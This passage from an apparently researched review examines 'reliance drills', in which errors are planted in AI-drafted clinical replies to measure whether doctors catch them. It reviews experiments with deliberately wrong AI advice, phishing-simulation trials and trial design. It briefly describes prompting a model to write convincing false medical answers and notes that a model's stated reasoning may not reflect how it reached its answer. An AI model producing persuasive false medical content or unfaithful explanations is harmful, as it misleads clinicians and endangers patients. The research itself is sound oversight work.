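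Hunter and colleagues mention this kind of measure as a possible way to score over-reliance and under-reliance together, but say that applying it in real settings needs more research. To calculate it, a drill programme would have to record the clinicians' own answers and their responses to good advice. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, but a doctor can keep part of a draft and rewrite the rest. Because no two patient messages are the same, nobody can know exactly how well an ideal decision-maker would have done. Guo and colleagues had to approximate that score in their examples.

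### How many drills a score needs

A doctor who reads 40 AI drafts a day for 220 days reads 8,800 in a year. At Hunter and colleagues' suggested rate of one drill per thousand emails, about nine of them would contain a planted error. If the doctor misses three, the observed miss rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 70%. The result could come from a careful doctor who had a bad week or from one who hardly reads the drafts.

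Comparing doctors with each other by drill score is also unreliable. Suppose all 50 doctors in a department have the same one-in-three chance of missing a planted error. After nine drills each, about one doctor would have a perfect record by chance, and about two would have missed six or more errors. A manager would see one excellent doctor and two poor ones, even though all 50 are equally likely to miss an error.

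The problem is worse when d' is calculated for one doctor. If the doctor catches all nine errors, the share of wrong advice accepted is zero, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors missed and 1 to the total number of errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It gives a doctor with no misses a rate of 5% and a doctor with one miss a rate of 15%. That one miss lowers d' by 0.6, six times the change in the 1,000-case example.

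Drills measure a whole department's miss rate more precisely than one doctor's. If 50 doctors complete nine drills each and miss a third of the 450, the interval narrows to about 29% to 38%. This calculation treats the results as independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this clustering by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 450 results give as much information as about 250 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 27% to 39%.

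Reusing the same errors makes the estimate even less precise. If the clinic sent the same nine errors to all 50 doctors, each error would form a cluster of 50 results. At the same correlation, the 450 drills would give only about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the interval would stretch from about 23% to 44%. Cusacovich and colleagues accounted for clustering by both doctor and case, since some doctors are better than others and some cases are harder.

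After a year of drills, a department can therefore make a rough estimate of how often its doctors miss a given type of planted error, and can detect a large change in that rate. With about 225 drills in each half of the year, the miss rate would have to fall by about nine percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by more after allowing for clustering. Nine drills per doctor can justify a conversation about a particular miss, but they are far too few to justify ranking or disciplining anyone. More frequent drills would make the estimate more precise, but more frequent errors might also change how carefully doctors read.

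### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

These intervals account only for chance. They don't show whether doctors who miss planted errors would also miss errors the AI makes itself. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes research where experimenters inserted false statements into a chatbot's answers, and research where members of the public dealt with language models' natural mistakes in ten medical scenarios. To learn about everyday safety, a clinic needs planted errors that resemble the natural ones.

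The method that Hunter and colleagues suggest for producing errors at scale may not produce errors like the ones a model makes on its own. They instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to give a false answer and make it as convincing as possible. Asked which heart condition goes with a widely split second heart sound, the model named aortic stenosis instead of atrial septal defect. It usually answers this question correctly without the instruction, so the planted error fell where a real mistake is unlikely.

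An AI's real mistakes may also occur in cases that clinicians tend to get wrong themselves. In Berger and colleagues' study, when one person working without AI had disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second person working without AI disagreed with it only 47% of the time. Many of these tasks had just two options, so anyone who was wrong necessarily gave the same answer as the AI. But the doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study could name any disease, and they still often made the same wrong diagnosis as an assistant whose suggestions they couldn't see.

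A planted error is fair if the doctor would have avoided it when working alone. If the AI's real errors mostly occur in cases that doctors also find hard, the planted errors will be easier to catch, and a department could do well in its drills but still miss most of the real ones. Planting errors that match the AI's real ones would better measure the danger to patients, but would give weaker evidence that reliance on the AI caused a miss.

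A drill score also depends on the kind of mistake planted. Swapping one drug for another tests whether a doctor notices a wrong statement, but in the draft to the family of the child with ketoacidosis, the greater danger was the missing instruction to seek urgent care. Suppose that 60% of a model's real errors are omissions, of which doctors miss half, and 40% are wrong statements, of which they miss a fifth. Doctors then miss 38% of the real errors, but a drill that plants only wrong statements would give a miss rate of 20%. A planted error can also be easier to spot because the edited sentence clashes with the rest of the draft, whereas a model's own mistake may fit the surrounding text.

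How often the AI is wrong also affects the result. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography test, many of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Sánchez warns against applying the test's results directly to practice, partly because the readers were responding to a simulated product rather than a deployed one. A drill on a working system at least tests doctors with an AI whose track record they have had time to learn.

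A clinic could make the planted errors more realistic by using the model's own past mistakes, in about the proportions in which they occur. To find those mistakes, it would do better to have reviewers check a random sample of drafts against patients' records than to rely on doctors' reports, which would leave out the mistakes nobody noticed. It would need to repeat this review whenever the supplier changed the model, since a new version may make different mistakes.

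## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice

There are no results from live drills, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that gave clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and recorded who followed it. Some teams wrote the errors themselves, while others used mistakes a language model had made, which are more realistic but harder to control. The participants knew they were in a study, and few got the immediate feedback that a reliance drill includes.

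### Images with the wrong suggestion

In *Do as AI say* (2021), an early experiment of this kind, physicians judged eight cases with diagnostic advice, and their decisions varied with that advice. The researchers suggested that hospitals could introduce a new decision aid with a library of test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. The sample leaned towards less experienced physicians, who may be more inclined to rely on advice.

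In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues compared how 27 radiologists with different levels of experience graded mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. When the AI suggested the right grade, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly for about 80% of scans. When it suggested a wrong grade, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%, according to figures that Sánchez reviews.

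Experience therefore made little difference except when the AI was wrong, when it made a large one. Even so, the most experienced group was more than 35 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been hard to grade regardless of the AI.

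### Errors in drafts and diagnoses

More recent experiments have used text from language models. One, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, used the simulated inbox with the ketoacidosis message to test 20 doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. For each of the four drafts with a factual error or harmful omission, at least 13 doctors missed the problem, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of these problems, and only one doctor addressed all four.

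Medical Economics reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. They missed the error in about 67% of all the erroneous drafts, so they must have edited between a fifth and a third of them without correcting the error.

In a survey, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful and 75% called them safe to use, although the average doctor had just let through two or three unsafe replies. A doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the tool, so staff's stated trust in their AI is a poor measure of how well they check it. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone, though probably few would have done so for a child with textbook signs of ketoacidosis.

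Teaching doctors how AI fails doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the model's original recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

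Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

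These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the 14.4-point gap in preferred diagnoses came entirely from the other three cases, where it would have been about 29 points. Consulting the AI was also optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. If the flawed advice affected only the doctors who looked at it, the gap among them in those three cases would be roughly 40 points.

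The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the effect of over-reliance from the effect of missing the help that the other group received. The sample was also small. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44 participants.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians notice that a tool is faulty after seeing what happens to their patients, using two online experiments with 223 participants who said they were practising doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

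In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. But the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer was 50 for both groups.

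The doctors' choices helped hide the error. At those average treatment rates, a doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 highly sensitive patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. This gap would have made the labels look right, even though it arose only because the doctor had treated fewer patients in the second group. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at nearly the same rate (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17). In a real clinic, the false label would have led to about five fewer recoveries in the second group.

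In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. The AI was not the only cause, because people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The 20-point difference between the two ratings is better evidence of the label's influence.

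Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, so medical training seems to have offered little protection in this task. In the first experiment, doctors who thought well of AI in general, or who rated this system as reliable, did not follow the labels significantly more than the others.

Following the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues concede that the results can't fully distinguish bias from sensible deference to the only guidance available. Deference is a weaker explanation for the ratings at the end, when each doctor had seen 60 outcomes. The task was artificial, with no medical history or colleagues to consult, but the results are a reason to doubt that clinicians will discover a tool's errors just by using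 it. Real patients recover or deteriorate over weeks, and their doctors seldom see such clear outcomes.

### Do explanations help?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians find it easier to spot a wrong AI answer when they can see why the AI reached it. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

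The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The last group saw a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of how the model reached its diagnosis. The researchers planted no errors and left the model's own mistakes in place.

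| Output shown | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

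The table gives ranges because results differed depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain in the chain-of-thought group was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge when to follow or override the model.

Their figures only partly support this conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated far fewer of the model's mistakes than those who saw the list, but about as many as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers without making them better at rejecting wrong ones. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. That format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers analysed only the cases that the model got right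 in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The result for lists is more striking, because doctors are trained to think in lists of possible diagnoses and might expect a list to keep their minds open. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis listed was wrong, the right one was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five feels complete. But the model made different mistakes in each format, so the groups did not see the same set of wrong answers. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without seeing the model's answer, as the Spanish family doctors did in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation.

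Other research is less encouraging about explanations. Teng and colleagues found that misleading explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues themselves note that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. A doctor can then find nothing wrong with the reasoning and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

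An explanation is probably most useful when it includes something the doctor can check. If a draft reply says that ibuprofen is safe because the patient takes no blood thinners, the doctor can check the medication list. A general paragraph about the benefits of ibuprofen gives the doctor nothing similar to check. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation.

### Experience and knowledge

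Liu and colleagues report that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong AI advice more often, and the mammography experiment fits that pattern. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, show why a hospital can't simply keep AI away from juniors. They asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, from those just out of residency to consultant haematologists, to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases.

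Each doctor made a diagnosis from the admission record alone, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and gave a final answer after reading the model's reasoning. The less experienced doctors became significantly more accurate with the AI's help, but they also had the least knowledge to recognise bad advice. The specialists did not become significantly more accurate. When the model's suggestions did not include the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve and some did worse.

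Yu and colleagues recorded each doctor's first answer, so their study can distinguish over-reliance from a failure to improve. The study included 28 doctors, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about each level of seniority.

Experience seems to help mainly when it lets clinicians reach their own answer and compare it with the AI's. An experienced radiologist can look at a mammogram and see that the AI's suggestion is wrong, but no doctor has experience of Lyndsay syndrome, and the doctors in that experiment behaved much like the public. On this evidence, general skills matter less. The flawed recommendations lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores despite their course. Seeing the model's reasoning helped the US radiologists by a broadly similar amount regardless of their experience or IT skills.

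Confidence is a poor guide to whether a clinician has resisted bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed children, both with and without a decision aid. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the aid, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence was not related to whether the aid was right. Wrong advice also affected trainees and fully trained clinicians differently.

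### Difficulty of checking, timing and workload

Clinicians defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to research that Liu and colleagues review. Results from separate experiments are compatible with this. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only 14% of cases, whereas doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the errors in drafted replies to patients. A picture is quicker to recheck than a draft, which a doctor has to compare with the patient's message and record.

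But the two experiments differed in other ways. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the 14% covers only cases they had initially got right. The doctors with the inbox saw the draft straight away, so nobody knows which errors they would have avoided without it. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 14% and 67% comes from the difficulty of checking. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in two versions of a draft, one with the relevant part of the patient's record beside it and one without.

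Timing affects how clinicians use good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming their first ideas, but had little benefit afterwards. Asking clinicians to answer first may therefore protect them from wrong suggestions but also make right ones less helpful. This fits the results for the dermatologists, who rarely changed their minds in either direction.

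There is little direct evidence about time pressure. None of the experiments described here gave one group less time than another and compared how many errors each accepted. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the US radiologists had no upper limit, yet many in both trials followed wrong advice, so the problem can occur without haste. Haste may still make it worse, as AHRQ suggests high workload does, and a doctor clearing a full inbox in the evening has far less than 12 minutes for each message.

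### Whether clinicians are better off overall

Wrong advice can do harm even while the tool as a whole improves care. The net change in accuracy depends on three quantities:

net change = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

In an invented example, right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points over working alone, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises by about 3 points overall. If researchers test the same clinicians with advice that is right half the time, accuracy falls by 12.5 points, even though the clinicians rely on the AI in the same way. The AI has to be right about 86% of the time for clinicians to be as accurate overall as they are alone.

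The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial compared right advice with wrong advice. Without an unaided comparison, their results can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Most of the estimated 29-point gap in the Pakistani trial was harm if the doctors would have done almost as well without AI as with good recommendations, but lost benefit if they would have done badly alone.

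Studies that include unaided work show more favourable results. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, the AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations (38%). Doctors still named the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 2.7 to 22.6 points. The improvement in their first-choice diagnosis was smaller and could have been due to chance. This difference may be because doctors can add an AI suggestion to a list of three without giving up their own first idea. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with its manufacturer.

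Küper and colleagues' dermatologists also improved slightly overall, with a net gain of 57 correct answers across the cases in which the AI disagreed with them. But some mistakes are more harmful than others, so patients could have been worse off if switching to the AI's answer caused more missed melanomas than it prevented.

In breast screening, researchers have measured the net effect of AI support in real patients. The large Swedish trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include tumours that readers missed. Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with the usual double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and cleared the same share of healthy women. The radiologists may well have followed some wrong AI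 readings, but the results include those cases and are still at least as good as with double reading.

This is consistent with the small British eye-tracking study, in which readers caught far fewer of certain cancers when the AI had missed them. A tool can help readers find more cancers overall but make them worse at finding the ones it misses, so women with those cancers don't benefit from the overall improvement.

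Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also made mistakes by sometimes rejecting good advice. This is part of the reason GPT-4 working alone outscored every group of radiologists, including those it advised. On those 20 cases, a radiologist who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have done better than the average colleague who weighed each one. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, since the researchers chose quiz cases with a single known answer and enough information to reach it.

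### How far the results carry over to practice

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than Hunter and colleagues' suggested rate of one planted error per thousand emails.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Unaided work for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | 12 of 50 (24%) | No |
| Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project | 4 of 18 (22%) | No |
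| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 (50%) | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 4 to 7 of 20 (20–35%) | Yes |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 (38%) | Yes |

The high error rates in these experiments probably exaggerate the total harm, because clinicians meet more bad advice in an hour than a good product might give them in weeks. But the same rates may understate how often clinicians would miss any particular error in ordinary work. Someone who has just caught two mistakes will probably look harder for a third, whereas a long run of sound advice encourages complacency.

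Using invented cases could have biased the results in either direction. Participants may have checked the advice less carefully because they knew no patient would be harmed, or more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. *Do as AI say* acknowledges that a web-based task can't fully reproduce the risk of a real decision. Such a task also leaves out discussion with colleagues. A junior doctor who is unsure about an AI diagnosis on a ward can ask a consultant, but the doctors in these experiments mostly had to decide alone.

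Many of the samples were small, and none represents clinicians in general. Vinas and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied on participants' word that they were doctors. Qazi and colleagues' volunteers had chosen to take a 20-hour course on AI, so they may have been more enthusiastic about it than most doctors. The experiments covered a single session or a few hours of work, so they can't show how reliance changes over months with the same tool.

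Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and the Pakistani trial and the Spanish simulation used GPT-4o, both of which are now old. A newer model should make fewer mistakes on the same cases, so doctors who rely on it would do better overall. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because they are more likely to involve difficult cases and come with a convincing argument. The miss rate in a clinic using a current model could therefore be higher or lower than the two-thirds found in the simulated inbox.

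## Whether testing and feedback help clinicians catch errors

Experiments with planted errors give strong evidence that such tests can expose missed mistakes, such as a dangerous draft that a doctor was about to send. There is less evidence that feedback helps people catch later mistakes, and most of it comes from outside medicine. Nobody appears to have measured how long any improvement lasts in clinicians who use AI.

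### Training with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether seeing a machine make mistakes leads people to check it more carefully. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants who saw rare failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Participants who checked little were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that exposure to failures could reduce the risk of following bad advice but might not remove it.

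The type of failure matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system and analysed results from 23 engineering students. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the aid then failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter told the students how many faults they had detected. For the other group, the aid worked perfectly in training.

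In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and gave one false diagnosis. At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. But the training made no difference to how many students accepted the false diagnosis. Overall, 74% accepted it, and a fifth of these had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong.

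In an earlier experiment that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey summarise, training people with an aid that gave false diagnoses made them check its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they checked the system no more often when the aid reported no fault. A clinic that plants only wrong drug names may therefore teach its doctors to check drug names, but they might still miss a draft that leaves out the instruction to take a sick child to hospital. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recommend exposing users to failures of each main function of an aid, which for a clinic would mean planting omissions as well as false statements.

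The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the trained students failed to notice. One real failure seems to have taught the warned group what the others had learned in training. Doctors may not learn this way, because those who overlook an error in a letter may never hear what happened to the patient. Drills should therefore help most where real errors are discovered late or never.

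These were small laboratory experiments, and the life-support test came in the same session as the training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training can't prevent it. Training can still reduce the bias without eliminating it, since some students still missed faults after training that had helped most of their group.

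### Confidence signals and classroom exercises

A clinic could also warn doctors about doubtful advice as they read it, without running drills. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this approach in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

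The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings came from averaging the output of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

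That figure pools all six cases, so it doesn't show how the signals affected the use of correct advice. It could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the three flawed cases and no change on the others, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones. Such a loss would mean the signals had put doctors off some good advice. Qazi and colleagues plan to release participants' data when the article is published, which could allow other researchers to calculate the effects on flawed and sound cases separately.

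The trial tests a traffic-light signal rather than drills. It used planted errors to measure the doctors' performance, not to give them feedback. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry describes a single supervised session of about 75 minutes, so the trial can't show whether doctors would check more carefully once the signals were removed. Doctors might also come to rely on the traffic light. The other models that produce it can probably spot an error that a researcher has added to a sound answer, but on hard cases they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and show a green light.

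Hayden and colleagues began an exercise for medical students with a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then consulted a chatbot, which gave the most help to those who had done worst alone. Some students did worse with it despite the lecture, and Hayden and colleagues concluded that students didn't reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful. They recommend combining such exercises with a debriefing led by teachers. But they compared answers before and after the chatbot, not before and after the teaching, so they didn't test whether teaching helps.

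### Simulated phishing in hospitals

Simulated phishing is the large-scale practice most similar to a reliance drill. Anyone who clicks on the link in a fake scam email sees a page that explains the mistake. Hunter and colleagues describe reliance drills as a generalisation of these tests. Hospitals have used phishing simulations widely, and the US health department recommends running them monthly in medium and large healthcare organisations.

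*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this feedback at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The hospital sent 19,789 employees about one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees knew that the hospital ran such tests but not when, and it assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs.

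The hospital assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four of them, people who clicked a link saw training material. The material was either a page of text or a set of interactive questions, and its advice was either general or specific to the email. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message. The table shows the results for five of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, group without training | Clicked, four groups with training |
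|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The average click rate across all ten emails was 13.76% without training and 12.04% with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on the least convincing email, compared with about 31% for the most convincing.

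The effect was small partly because only people who clicked received any training, and most of them paid it little attention. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more conscientious, but people who completed a page of text showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive questions helped.

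The trial also shows that people who pass one test often fail a later one. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked on a fake email, but by the end of the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and fell for the eighth. A doctor who catches a few planted errors could likewise miss the next one, so giving feedback only to those who fail would be a mistake.

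Earlier hospital studies looked more encouraging. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* analysed more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals. The median click rate was 16.7%, and the odds of clicking were lower after repeated campaigns. But Ho and colleagues, criticising studies without an untrained group, point out that clicks can also fall because the later emails are less convincing. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) found that customised emails were much more likely than a general one to fool people at an Italian hospital with over 6,000 staff.

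Feedback can even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees offered voluntary training after a mistake became more likely to fall for later phishing emails than those who weren't offered it. The researchers suggest that the training may have given staff a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Warnings on suspicious emails did work, and a short warning worked about as well as one that listed the reasons for suspicion. This fits Qazi's trial, where doctors also got their warning when they needed it.

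*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a six-week study of 4,554 employees, found that phishing training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. Ho and colleagues describe a related finding that employees who received training did no better than those who only received emails warning of the consequences of failing future tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded of the threat. A clinic could remind doctors that AI drafts contain errors without planting any, but reminders may not be enough. In the life-support experiment, a warning alone was much less effective than experiencing a failure.

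### How long the gains last

Evidence on how long the benefits of training last comes mainly from security courses. In some of the studies Ho and colleagues review, people did better on quizzes immediately after a course but had returned to their original level four to five months later. In another, the benefit disappeared after a month. At UC San Diego Health, staff who had taken the annual security course within the past month clicked on fake emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

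If the effect of feedback on clinical errors wears off as quickly, the drill rate that Hunter and colleagues suggest would be too low to maintain the benefit. A doctor who handled 20 drafts a day and missed one in three planted errors would get feedback only about once every seven months. If the clinic also told doctors when they caught a planted error, this doctor would get feedback about every ten weeks. Another option is to run more frequent drills on simulated cases, which would add no errors to live work.

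Doctors might remember a near miss with a patient's medicine for longer than a lesson about passwords, but the clinical experiments ended too soon to confirm this.

### How far the phishing comparison holds

An employee who stopped clicking on email links altogether would get a perfect score in a phishing test. Ho and colleagues counted clicks on fake emails but not the genuine messages that staff ignored. A hospital may be able to tolerate a few unread messages about vacation policy in return for better security. But clinicians should accept most AI advice. If they became equally suspicious of it, they would reject good advice too, and patients could be worse off even if clinicians missed far fewer errors.

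The task also differs from spotting a phishing email, which often contains clues such as a sender's address that doesn't match the displayed name. A draft that wrongly recommends ibuprofen comes from the clinic's own software and looks like every other draft, so the doctor needs clinical knowledge and the patient's medication list to see what is wrong. Drills could encourage doctors to routinely compare each drug in a draft with that list, which would be the nearest equivalent to checking an email's sender.

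Other differences might make drills more effective than phishing tests. Ho and colleagues suggest that staff pay little attention to training because security is secondary to their work. Avoiding dangerous advice is central to a doctor's work, so a doctor may take more interest in why a draft was wrong. A release block would also hold the reply until the doctor had corrected it, whereas a hospital employee can close a training page immediately. The phishing trials suggest that brief feedback would bring modest gains, but they don't show how large the effect would be in clinical work.

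### What a trial of drills would need to show

A convincing trial would need to compare clinicians who receive drills and feedback with similar clinicians who use the same AI without drills. A third group should receive only occasional reminders that the AI makes mistakes. If reminders worked as well as drills, there would be little reason to plant errors. Researchers might have to randomise whole clinics instead of individual doctors, because colleagues would talk about the drills.

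The final test should include kinds of errors that the drills did not use, such as omissions if the drills planted false statements. Otherwise doctors could do well by learning to look for one type of mistake. Researchers would also need to vary which errors each group saw at each stage. If everyone saw the hard errors first and the easy ones last, performance would appear to improve even if nobody had learned anything.

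Researchers would have to measure how many errors clinicians caught, how often they rejected correct advice, and how long they took. To find out whether the benefit lasts, they could stop the drills and retest the clinicians after one, three and six months, using archived cases to avoid risk to patients. Researchers would also need evidence from everyday work that clinicians caught more of the AI's own errors.

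Such a trial could be feasible if drills had a large effect. If clinicians missed 40% of errors without drills and 30% with them, researchers would need about 350 responses to wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the responses were independent. If each clinician saw five errors and the correlation between their responses was 0.1, the trial would need about 100 clinicians per group. But if drills reduced misses only from 40% to 35%, the same proportional reduction that phishing training achieved in clicks, it would need about 400 clinicians per group. Few clinics could run a trial of that size alone, so several hospitals would have to agree on the errors, feedback and outcomes beforehand.

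## Planted test cases in mammography, laboratories, pharmacies and airports

Some employers already mix test items into real work, and their experience suggests how a live drill could run and what it might find. None of the schemes below deliberately worsens an AI system's advice, so they test whether people notice a problem but not whether software led them to miss it.

### Known cancers in a working screening service

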